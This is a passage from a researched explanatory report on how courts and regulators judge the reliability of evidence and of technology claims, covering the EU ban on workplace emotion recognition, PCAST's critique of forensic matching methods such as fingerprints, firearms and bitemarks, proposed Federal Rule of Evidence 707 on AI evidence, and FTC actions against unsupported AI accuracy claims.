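But this argument does not account for the people the software misses. If it detects only a small share of dangerously anxious operators, a factory that trusts it may relax its other precautions, as the National Research Council feared agencies would do if they trusted the polygraph. The guidelines limit safety uses to what is strictly necessary and call for checking whether a less intrusive method would work. They suggest a written expert opinion as a possible safeguard, but they do not set a minimum accuracy or require a study in the conditions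 where the employer will use the system. The objection therefore still applies to any safety system that needs to catch most dangerous cases.

Defenders of the ban can reply that it also rests on intrusion and unequal power, which Recital 44 cites alongside the weak science. A shopper who dislikes the cameras can go elsewhere, but an employee or pupil usually can't, and may also struggle to challenge a wrong result. This explains why the same language app can be lawful at home and unlawful at school. Better software might not get the ban lifted, because a system that really could read employees' emotions would intrude on them even more.

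The reply explains what the Act prohibits better than what it leaves out. Article 5(1)(f) does not apply to police officers questioning a suspect, although a suspect has less freedom to walk away than most employees and more to lose from a mistake. The guidelines mention lie detectors among the law enforcement uses of emotion recognition. Outside work and education, emotion recognition systems count as high-risk, so they must meet other requirements but remain lawful unless another rule prohibits them. The US Congress similarly restricted polygraph tests by private employers, but not by the government, in 1988.

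### Enforcement and amendments up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 5(1)(f). In Denmark, the digital agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen enforces this ban and several others in the Act. Its information sheet, *Forbudt brug af AI*, states that AI cannot reliably infer people's emotions from data, whereas Recital 44 mentions only "serious concerns". In *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026), the agency announced that it had finished its first inspections of prohibited AI practices. The inspections covered telemarketing, among other sectors, but may not have concerned emotion recognition.

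The EU has since also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban on emotion recognition seems unchanged. Other amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed parts of the Act and set new deadlines in 2027, according to Addicting Info's *The EU AI Act explained*. The delay may affect the rules for high-risk systems, which cover emotion recognition in shops and policing.

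The clearest official action so far concerned written messages, which the Commission's guidelines place outside the ban. Myndoor, an Italian start-up, sells employers a plug-in for Slack and Teams. Employees can choose to let it analyse their messages for signs of stress. If at least ten of them use it in a week, the employer can get a report on their combined stress levels. Only one company had received such a report.

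According to PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026), Italy's data protection authority formally warned in May 2026 that giving employers these reports would probably violate data protection rules. In a small workforce, an employer might be able to work out whose stress the report described. The authority did not impose a fine or find that anyone had yet broken the law.

The decision, Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), relies mainly on Italian employment law, which prohibits employers from collecting information irrelevant to the job. It cites Article 5(1)(f) in support, without discussing whether the ban covers text. The authority warned that language models can make errors that are hard to detect, and called their reliability an essential condition for lawful use. But it did not need to test whether the plug-in could measure stress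 for its main argument, because Italian law bars employers from learning about their employees' emotional state even if the measurement is accurate.

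## Forensic matching methods in criminal courts

Forensic examiners often compare a trace from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint or a fired bullet, with a sample from a suspect, and tell a court whether the two came from the same source. US federal judges have to decide whether such methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear about them. Their decision is supposed to depend on the evidence that the method works, whereas the European ban on emotion recognition applies even to a system with a good validation study. In 2016 a group of presidential advisers found that several matching methods, some in use for most of a century, lacked evidence that they worked. Courts kept admitting most of them, though some judges limited what examiners could say.

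### Daubert and Rule 702

The test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about a drug rather than forensic science. The families of two children born with serious birth defects blamed Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug the mothers had taken during pregnancy. The manufacturer's expert reviewed more than 30 published studies, none of which found that the drug caused malformations. The families' experts relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of other people's data. The lower courts excluded this testimony under the "general acceptance" rule from *Frye*.

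The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye* in federal courts. Judges now had to decide for themselves whether an expert's method was scientifically valid and whether it fitted the question in the case. The Court suggested five things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it, usually through publication
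- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for carrying it out
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

Judges may weigh these factors as they see fit, and general acceptance no longer settles the matter. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that the decision would turn judges into "amateur scientists". In 1995, the appeals court applied the new test and excluded the families' experts again. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on technical skill or experience, so the test covers firearms examiners even if they call their work a craft.

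Under Rule 702, the side offering an expert must now show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The official note to the 2023 amendment specifically advises forensic examiners to avoid claiming certainty when their method is subjective, and advises judges to get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

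For years judges seldom used these powers against the prosecution's forensic experts. They could cite decades of decisions admitting the same methods, and examiners accepted the methods they practised. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* recounts that in 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found there had been "little rigorous systematic research" to validate many of these methods. In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers, what more could be done.

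### What PCAST required

PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) divides validity into two parts, which correspond to the last two requirements of Rule 702. One part, foundational validity, requires studies showing that a method is accurate and gives consistent results when the same examiner or a different one repeats the comparison. Researchers must have measured how accurate and consistent the method is, and those levels must suit its intended use.

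Validity as applied concerns the particular case. The examiner must be able to use the method well, must have used it properly, and must describe the result without exaggeration. Regular proficiency tests can show the examiner's ability. An examiner who reports a match should therefore tell the jury how often the method produced false matches in studies, and whether those studies used samples like those in the case.

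Some methods, such as the analysis of DNA from one person, follow fixed steps that leave little to judgment. In others, the examiner judges whether two patterns are similar enough to count as a match. PCAST held that only a "black-box" study can establish the validity of these subjective methods.

To test firearms examiners, researchers might fire bullets from many guns and pair them, some from the same gun and others from different guns. The examiners call each pair a match, an exclusion or inconclusive. Since the researchers know which gun fired each bullet, they can count the mistakes. This is called a black-box study because the researchers don't study how the examiners reason.

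A study's design can greatly affect the error rates it measures. In a "closed-set" study, the examiner receives, for example, ten bullets and test shots from ten guns, and every bullet came from one of those guns. An examiner who has matched nine bullets correctly can match the tenth by elimination. In a real case, the right gun may not be among those tested. PCAST (2017), in an addendum to its report, found that closed-set studies had underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than 100-fold.

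### Fingerprints, firearms and bitemarks

PCAST found two suitable studies of fingerprints and one of firearms. The table gives their results for pairs that came from different sources, leaving out inconclusive answers:

| Study | False matches | False positive rate | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 0.17% (1 in 604) | 0.33% (1 in 306) |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 4.2% (1 in 24) | 5.4% (1 in 18) |
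| Firearms, Ames Laboratory, 2014 | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% (1 in 66) | 2.2% (1 in 46) |

The last column gives an upper limit on the error rate, because a study with a few errors might have had a few more with different examiners or pairs. This upper 95% limit is the highest true error rate still reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate were any higher, so few errors would turn up in a study less than 5% of the time.

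PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison has foundational validity, but that its error rate is higher than many jurors would expect. It wanted jurors to hear that false positives could be as frequent as 1 in 18, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Presidential Council Issues Report Arguing That Ballistics Testimony Should Not Be Admitted*. That figure may be too pessimistic, because 35 of the 42 false matches in the Miami-Dade study may have been clerical errors. Excluding them lowers the upper limit to 1 in 73, although clerical errors can also lead to wrongful imprisonment.

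Firearms analysis fell short because PCAST wanted at least two suitable studies, so that one could confirm the other, and only the Ames Laboratory study existed. In that study, as in the polygraph studies, the error rate depends heavily on how inconclusive answers are counted. Examiners called about a third of the different-gun pairs inconclusive. PCAST left these out when calculating the false positive rate because an inconclusive answer doesn't incriminate anyone. Including them would lower the rate to about 1%.

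Even with an error rate of 1 in 66, a wide search can produce false matches. Suppose an examiner compares a bullet with test shots from 200 guns, none of which fired it, and reaches a conclusion about each. The examiner will wrongly match about three of the guns to the bullet. A match is much stronger evidence if other evidence has already led police to a single gun. The formula for predictive value applies here as it does to polygraph screening, but jurors usually have no figure for the base rate.

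PCAST found no studies establishing that bitemark analysis is valid, and considerable research suggesting that it is not. False positive rates in the few small experiments were mostly above 10%. PCAST also found no studies that supported linking a shoeprint to one particular shoe by its nicks and scratches.

Microscopic hair comparison also performed poorly. In a 2002 FBI study, DNA tests showed that 11% of the hairs examiners had found indistinguishable came from different people. PCAST called this error rate "stunningly high". The 11% is the share of reported matches that were wrong, not the false positive rate, so the predictive value of a match was 89%. That value would be lower in cases where the other evidence against the suspect was weaker.

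### What a perfect record proves

Examiners sometimes say that they have never made a known mistake, or that their method has never produced one. The same statistics show how much evidence of accuracy a perfect test record provides.

Let p be the true false positive rate, and suppose examiners judge n pairs from different sources. The chance of avoiding a false match on one pair is 1−p. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of avoiding one on all n pairs is (1−p) multiplied by itself n times. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

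(1−p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1−p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1−p) is approximately −p. So n·p is about 3, and:

p ≈ 3/n

For example, suppose a laboratory's examiners judge 100 pairs of bullets from different guns and make no false matches. The upper limit on their false-match rate is about 3/100, or 3% (the exact figure is 2.95%), so the laboratory can't rule out one false match in every 34 comparisons. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 such comparisons without a mistake. An examiner who has passed a proficiency test of 20 such pairs has shown only that the rate is probably below 14%.

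The rule also assumes that the test pairs are as hard as those in real cases and that errors are independent. If one examiner in ten is careless, or one pair in fifty is unusually deceptive, errors will cluster, and 100 comparisons will provide less information than the formula suggests.

Independence also matters when a second examiner checks the first one's match. The blog Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law (2016) points out that if two examiners each make false matches 1.52% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.0231% of the time, or about once in 4,300 comparisons. In that case, PCAST's figure for firearms could be far too high for a laboratory that checks its matches.

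But examiners' errors are often not independent. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Other FBI examiners and an outside expert appointed by the court confirmed the match. The FBI had found Mayfield by searching a large database for similar prints, so all the examiners were comparing unusually similar prints. Some of them also knew that a colleague had already declared a match.

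### Objections to the report

The Justice Department rejected PCAST's recommendations on the day the report came out. Kaminar writes in a Texas prosecutors' journal that the FBI called PCAST's criteria "subjectively derived" and accused it of disregarding many published studies that met them. The National District Attorneys Association accused PCAST of usurping the courts' constitutional role.

In response to the complaint about studies, PCAST asked for any suitable ones it had missed. It received replies from 26 parties and considered the more than 400 papers they cited, most of which it had already reviewed. According to PCAST's addendum, the Justice Department told it in late December 2016 that it had no additional studies to offer. Nobody produced another properly designed black-box study of firearms.

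Firearms examiners then argued that PCAST had wrongly dismissed some of the studies it did review. The OSAC Firearms and Toolmarks Subcommittee's *Response to the PCAST Call for Additional References* accused PCAST of ignoring critical details in them. The subcommittee defended studies that present examiners with sets of bullets, because examiners often begin real cases by sorting ammunition from a crime scene. PCAST replied that a study has to test the claim examiners make when they testify, which is that a particular gun fired a particular bullet, rather than their ability to sort ammunition.

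The complaint about self-made criteria is partly right, because no scientific rule requires two studies rather than one. Stephen Bunch, a firearms researcher, reasonably proposed extracting what information one can from an imperfect study. He estimated an upper limit of 4.3% from his own 2003 study of eight FBI examiners. PCAST left open whether one good study, together with weaker ones, might satisfy a court. But its central requirement, that someone test whether examiners get the right answer, is more than a personal preference, since testing is also the first *Daubert* factor.

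Many forensic organisations suggested that a method could be valid without such a test. Some relied on research suggesting that every fingerprint or gun barrel is unique, and others on examiners' experience, training and certification. PCAST accepted that all of these were valuable but did not accept that they could replace a test. Even if every gun leaves unique marks, an examiner may not be able to tell two similar guns apart. Experience doesn't help much if examiners rarely find out that they were wrong. PCAST noted that none of the organisations had identified another way to establish how accurate a subjective method is.

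Fingerprint examiners had a better argument, because they feared that laboratories would spend their limited research money on black-box studies and neglect "white-box" studies, which investigate how examiners reach their conclusions. White-box research can help turn a subjective method into an objective one. PCAST agreed that white-box research was the better investment for fingerprints, since black-box studies had already measured fingerprint examiners' accuracy. Examiners in other fields could abandon their subjective method and develop an objective one, but they could not use research on how they reach conclusions as evidence that those conclusions were correct.

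The examiners also compared themselves with doctors, who often treat patients based on experience. PCAST answered that no rule of evidence requires a doctor's methods to be reliable, and that a doctor acts for the patient's benefit and with the patient's consent; a criminal defendant has not consented to the examiner's work.

PCAST had no power to exclude evidence, and it had written that the decision to admit firearms analysis "belongs to the courts", so the charge that it had usurped the courts' role seems exaggerated. The U.S. Department of Justice nevertheless published a formal rebuttal in January 2021, over four years after PCAST's report. The Department still denied that only appropriately designed black-box studies can establish error rates.

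### What courts did with the findings

Courts still admit fingerprint evidence, often citing PCAST's finding that the method is valid. They have paid less attention to PCAST's advice to tell jurors the error rate.

Most courts have also continued to admit firearms evidence, but some have restricted the examiner's conclusions. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a judge in Washington, D.C., allowed the examiner to say only that the gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland ordered a new trial in a murder case because an examiner had testified without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The court thought the research could support testimony that the marks were consistent with that gun, but nothing stronger. Three of the seven judges dissented.

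By then researchers had carried out a second large black-box study of firearms examiners. The examiners wrongly matched fewer than 1% of the pairs from different guns, which supports the method. But they called more than half of those pairs inconclusive. Examiners who know they are being tested may avoid difficult decisions that they would make in a real case. If so, the study would understate the errors they make at work. This possibility was one of the Maryland court's main concerns.

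Limiting the examiner's words prevents false certainty, but a juror who hears that a gun "could not be excluded" cannot tell whether the same is true of three other guns or three million. Reporting the measured error rate, as PCAST proposed, would be more informative. Prosecutors may not like this, but it could help them too, since a match with an error rate of 1 or 2% is still strong evidence when other facts point to the same gun.

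### Bitemarks in Texas

In April 2016, five months before PCAST's report, the Texas Forensic Science Commission recommended that the state's courts stop admitting bitemark comparisons. The commission, a state agency of seven scientists and two lawyers, investigates complaints about forensic work. The Innocence Project, which represents prisoners who say they were wrongly convicted, had asked it on Steven Chaney's behalf to examine bitemark comparison.

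A Dallas jury convicted Chaney of murder in 1987. Nine witnesses gave him an alibi. But a forensic dentist testified that there was only a "one to a million" chance that anyone else had left a mark on the victim's arm, a figure that no study supported.

The commission learned of an experiment in which the researchers Iain Pretty and Adam Freeman showed certified forensic dentists photographs of 100 injuries. The dentists first had to say whether each photograph showed enough evidence to judge whether the injury was a bitemark. They were unanimous on only 4, and dentists who can't agree on whether a mark is a bite can't dependably identify who made it.

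The commission recommended that courts exclude bitemark comparisons until research showed, among other things, that dentists could agree on which injuries were human bites. This recommendation put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to use the method, as Rule 702 does in theory. The commission also arranged for a review of old convictions.

The recommendation did not bind any judge, so bitemark comparison is not banned from Texas courts. But the recommendation gave defence lawyers an official finding to cite. Before that they had none, and a judge could simply follow earlier decisions. In 2018 the state's highest criminal court declared Chaney innocent, after he challenged his conviction under a Texas law that lets prisoners do so when later science contradicts the evidence at trial.

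The commission could be stricter about bitemark comparison than the courts were about firearms because it had evidence against the technique as well as a shortage of evidence for it. Being strict may also have been easier because bitemarks appear in few cases, whereas a similar recommendation on firearms would have affected prosecutions throughout the state.

### Matching by software

Crime laboratories also use software to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. The software calculates how much more probable the sample would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if they had not. PCAST found good evidence for this method only for mixtures of up to three people in which the suspect supplied at least 20% of the DNA. There had been little testing on other mixtures.

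In a murder case in upstate New York, two competing programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, gave different results on whether about 1% of the DNA in a sample was the defendant's. In August 2016 the judge excluded this kind of evidence because of insufficient validity testing, and the defendant was later acquitted.

PCAST met the developers of both programs. John Buckleton of STRmix agreed that the software needed testing on different kinds of mixtures. Mark Perlin of TrueAllele said that testing was unnecessary because it was mathematically impossible for his program's approach to incriminate the wrong person. PCAST disagreed. The mathematics was sound, but the program also made assumptions about DNA profiles that could be wrong, such as how often part of a profile fails to show up.

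Rule 702 applies when an expert presents such a result, but it is less clear what applies when no expert does. A police officer might run a facial recognition search and tell the jury whom it identified, without knowing how the software works or how often it is wrong. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules began working on this gap about three years ago.

### Proposed Rule 707

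The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft Rule 707 for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Under the draft, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted simple instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

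The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The most common complaint was that the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, warned that the rule could reach location data and surveillance footage, which courts admit every day. Others feared that poorer litigants could not afford the necessary experts. The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem.

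The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the draft rule would backfire by encouraging parties to offer unreliable evidence. More lawyers may try to present AI output without an expert if a rule explains how. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She seems to be right that the rule would make such evidence harder to admit than it is now. She also suggested the narrower phrase "computer-generated conclusions", which would exclude ordinary camera footage.

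The committee then revised the draft, and the version in its May report (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines. It keeps the four requirements and adds that the party offering the evidence must give the other side reasonable notice. That party must also ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though the court may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

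Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should ask whether the training data represents the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown the method to be reliable. That party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate.

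A system could therefore qualify in much the same way as a firearms examiner under PCAST's criteria if its accuracy has been measured, even though its reasoning is still obscure. The note doesn't say how low the error rate must be or how many test cases a study needs. If a developer reported no errors in 50 tests, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 6%, but a judge who did not know the 3/n rule might take the rate to be zero.

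On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised draft of Rule 707 for another round of comments, which is required before the rule can be adopted, because it wanted technical experts to examine the draft first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the committee's October 15 meeting in Boston opened with a panel on deepfakes, for which it has a separate draft rule. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Rule 707 had not been adopted by early December 2026, and the committee does not appear to have republished it.

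Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different solution in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He would extend the hearsay rule, which generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to cover what an AI system told them. An officer could not then simply testify that ChatGPT had named the defendant as the culprit. Bellin thinks the rule's many exceptions would let in the AI evidence that deserves to be heard. The committee had considered hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

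## Accuracy claims in AI advertising

Companies that sell AI products often advertise an accuracy figure that customers cannot check. The main US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can act against a seller who lacks adequate evidence for such a claim. Since 2024 it has done so against sellers of a detector of AI-written text, facial recognition software and weapons scanners. In these cases the FTC mainly decided what the sellers could say about their products, whereas a judge applying Rule 702 decides whether a jury may hear about a technique at all.

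### Evidence before the claim

The rule comes from the FTC's 1972 *Pfizer* decision. Pfizer had advertised that a sunburn treatment would anaesthetise nerves in the skin, and the FTC held that a company needs a reasonable basis for such a claim before making it. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review article on the decision, explains that the rule applies even to true claims.

The FTC (1984) gave a sensible reason for this rule in a policy statement. When a seller states a fact about a product, buyers assume the seller has grounds for it, and they would rely on the claim less if they knew it was a guess. A seller who guesses correctly has still misled buyers about having grounds for the claim.

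If an advertisement says or implies that the seller has a particular kind of support, as in "tests prove", the seller must have at least that. Otherwise the FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable by weighing six factors, which it first listed in *Pfizer*:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of producing the evidence
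- how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable.

The standard can therefore be very demanding for health claims. The FTC barred the maker of Aspercreme, a pain-relief cream, from advertising the cream as effective for minor pain without at least two well-controlled, double-blinded clinical studies. In such studies, neither patients nor researchers know who is getting the real cream. The company challenged the order before the D.C. Circuit in *Thompson Medical* (1986) and lost.

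Evidence a seller produces afterwards does not excuse the violation. But if later tests show that the claim was true, the FTC may decide not to bring a case or may write a narrower order.

### Workado's detector of AI-written text

Workado, an Arizona company then called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that highlighted sentences likely to have come from a chatbot. Unlimited use cost $49 a month. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company advertised on its website until June 2024 that the tool could tell human writing from AI writing with 98.3% accuracy, whether the text came from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude or Bard. It also said that the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

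Students in Norway, not Workado, had built the model behind the tool as part of an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it only on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from their test on academic writing the model had not seen. On a mixture of human and AI writing that was not academic, their best result was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The students had published these results, but Workado used the highest figure and ran no tests on the marketing copy that its customers mostly submitted. The 98.3% may have been correct for research abstracts, but it had no external validity for marketing copy.

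The FTC was also careless with the numbers. The complaint shows that the tool caught 53.2% of AI-written texts, which is its sensitivity, but the FTC's press release described 53% as its accuracy on general content. Chris Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human writing, and this tool probably did much better than that. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% came from the same test, and half the texts in it were AI-written, the tool must have cleared about 96% of the human ones, since the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%, and its false positive rate would be about 4%.

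Different customers need different figures. Marketers who wanted to know whether readers would recognise their copy as AI-written needed the sensitivity, so the comparison with a coin toss was fair for them. A teacher would need the predictive value. Suppose 100 of 1,000 student essays are AI-written. On the figures above, the tool flags about 53 of those and about 38 of the other 900, so roughly four in ten of the students it flags have done nothing wrong. The complaint mentions students wrongly accused of cheating as a possible harm, but it gives no false positive rate. Workado advertised such errors as a strength, claiming that the detector was "so good" that it would flag human writing if it sounded robotic.

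None of this justifies the 98.3% claim, and the *Pfizer* factors count heavily against Workado. It had advertised a precise figure, a mistake could have serious consequences for the writer, and testing would have been cheap. Unlike with lies or emotions, ground truth was easy to get, because the company could have collected marketing copy from before ChatGPT existed and asked several chatbots to write more.

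### What Workado has to do now

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the order became final in August 2025. The order bars the company from making any claim about how well its AI detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines "competent and reliable evidence" as tests, studies or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have carried out and evaluated the work objectively, and the profession must generally accept that such work gives accurate results. Adding the word "scientific" limits the evidence to tests, analyses, research and studies. Workado needs scientific evidence whenever professionals in the field would consider it appropriate. An experienced editor's opinion might support a claim that the tool's suggestions are useful, but hardly a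 claim that it is right 98% of the time.

Like the *Frye* rule for expert testimony, this definition relies on general acceptance, so it works best where a profession has settled methods. It is not obvious who the relevant professionals are for AI detectors. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing.

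The order's list of records is a better guide to what the FTC expects. Workado must keep its test data and protocols, any analysis of the results by type of error, documents on how it avoided testing the product on its own training data, and its reasons for thinking that the test data suits the product's expected uses. Trying to write down those reasons for the 98.3% claim would have revealed the problem. For five years after it last makes a claim, Workado must also keep any evidence it holds that contradicts the claim.

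The order lasts 20 years, and each violation could cost Workado up to $53,088. Workado paid no money in the settlement but had to email its subscribers about it. EPIC, the campaign group that had complained about HireVue, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC refused, saying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough protection. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) had described a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order mentions a provision on public statements but doesn't contain one, so customers still can't examine the evidence themselves.

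### Facial recognition and weapons scanners

IntelliVision, a Californian company, sold facial recognition software for home security systems. It claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, showed no racial or gender bias, and had learned from millions of faces. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for the accuracy and bias claims, and that the claim about millions of faces was false. According to the FTC, IntelliVision had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The variants presumably taught the software little about how other people look. The FTC also alleged that the company lacked good evidence that a photograph couldn't fool the system.

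Even a careful company would struggle to support a claim of "zero" bias, because no test can show that a difference is exactly zero. If the software is wrong about 1% of the time for both men and women, a test that found identical error rates would still need roughly 76,000 comparisons for each group to rule out a difference of 0.1 percentage points. If IntelliVision had run such a test, it could honestly have reported the largest difference compatible with its results.

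Under the settlement, which the FTC approved 5-0, the company may make claims about accuracy or bias only if it has competent and reliable testing of the technology. This seems stricter than the Workado order, since expert opinion without a test would not be enough.

Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to schools. According to Holyoak (2024), an FTC commissioner who supported the settlement, the company allegedly claimed without adequate support that its system could detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, and do both better than metal detectors. The first two claims conflict in practice. A more sensitive setting finds more knives but also stops more pupils carrying harmless metal objects, just as scoring a polygraph more suspiciously catches more spies but also accuses more loyal staff. A seller therefore has to report a system's miss rate and its false alarm rate at the same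 setting.

Schools could not easily have discovered a problem from experience, because so few pupils bring weapons that a scanner could miss most of them for months without an obvious failure. The proposed settlement banned Evolv from making unsupported claims about detecting weapons. It also let some schools cancel their contracts, which the FTC said generally tied them in for several years. The contracts covered were signed between April 2022 and June 2023, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*.

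### Policy changes in 2025 and 2026

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and try to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the agency set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first such step under the plan. The FTC concluded that the facts it had alleged against Rytr did not amount to a violation and that the order did not benefit consumers.

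The agency still seems to be policing accuracy claims. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* quotes its promise to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do, which the agency said Rytr had not done. It had also finalised the Workado order a month after the plan appeared. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay $930,000 in total. The firms had allegedly told customers, falsely, that they offered an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

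In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that companies which "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws, such as Colorado's, may be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the government should not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Their concern is reasonable, because judging whether a chatbot's answers are accurate is a much broader task than checking whether Workado had evidence for a number.

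### Medical devices and drugs

Nobody checked Workado's claim of 98.3% accuracy before customers saw it. If the company's tool had been made to detect skin cancer instead of AI writing, Workado might have had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before selling it, either with valid scientific evidence or by showing that the tool was equivalent to an older device.

Under drug law, the regulator can also remove a product that is already on sale. In 1962 Congress authorised the withdrawal of approval from drugs that lacked "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. The Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* opinion (1972) explains that this evidence had to come from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The FTC demanded similar evidence for Aspercreme, but its order restricted only what the maker could say about the cream.

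Approval before sale protects people who would never read an advertisement critically. It is also slow and expensive, and requiring clinical-style trials would make little sense for a tool that suggests livelier sentences. The FTC can adjust how much evidence it requires through the *Pfizer* factors, but it usually does so after the product has been on sale for some time.

### What the rule leaves alone

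A company that makes no claim, express or implied, needs no evidence under this rule. Another seller could offer the same Norwegian model as a way to "see how your writing reads" and never test it. The substantiation requirement may therefore lead companies to advertise more vaguely instead of testing more carefully, much as the Massachusetts lie detector law encourages vendors to stop mentioning honesty.

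The technique normally stays lawful as well. The FTC wrote an email for Workado to send to its subscribers, which includes a line saying the company hopes they will keep using the tool "as a guide". Workado did not have to send it to people who had used only the free version, or to students whose teachers had relied on a result. The order came 14 months after the advertisements stopped, and it binds only Workado. Because the company settled, no judge examined the evidence or said how much would have been enough.

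The FTC can also act against conduct that harms people without misleading anyone. It banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, alleging that the retailer had failed to take reasonable steps to protect customers. EPIC wanted the FTC to call Workado's conduct unfair too, but the agency thought a case about the company's accuracy claim fitted the facts better.

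### Safety claims by AI developers

The 1984 policy statement covers objective claims about a product "however conveyed", not only those in conventional advertisements. If a developer claimed on its product page that its chatbot refuses 99% of requests for dangerous instructions, the claim would closely resemble Workado's. The word "safe" alone is vaguer, though customers might reasonably take it to mean that someone has tested the product.

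A technical report on a model's risks is a harder case. The developer could argue that it wrote the report for researchers and officials and customers never relied on it. That argument would be weaker if its sales staff cited the report, or if business customers chose the model because of it. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have decided the question, but it has begun investigating the largest developers.

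In September, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible safety risks (Walker, 2026, Axios). On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. A person familiar with the inquiry said the demands covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Together, these records would help an agency check whether advertising claims were substantiated, because it could compare what a company told customers with what it knew at the time. But the demands are only a way to collect evidence, and the FTC may be more interested in the incidents than in the advertising.

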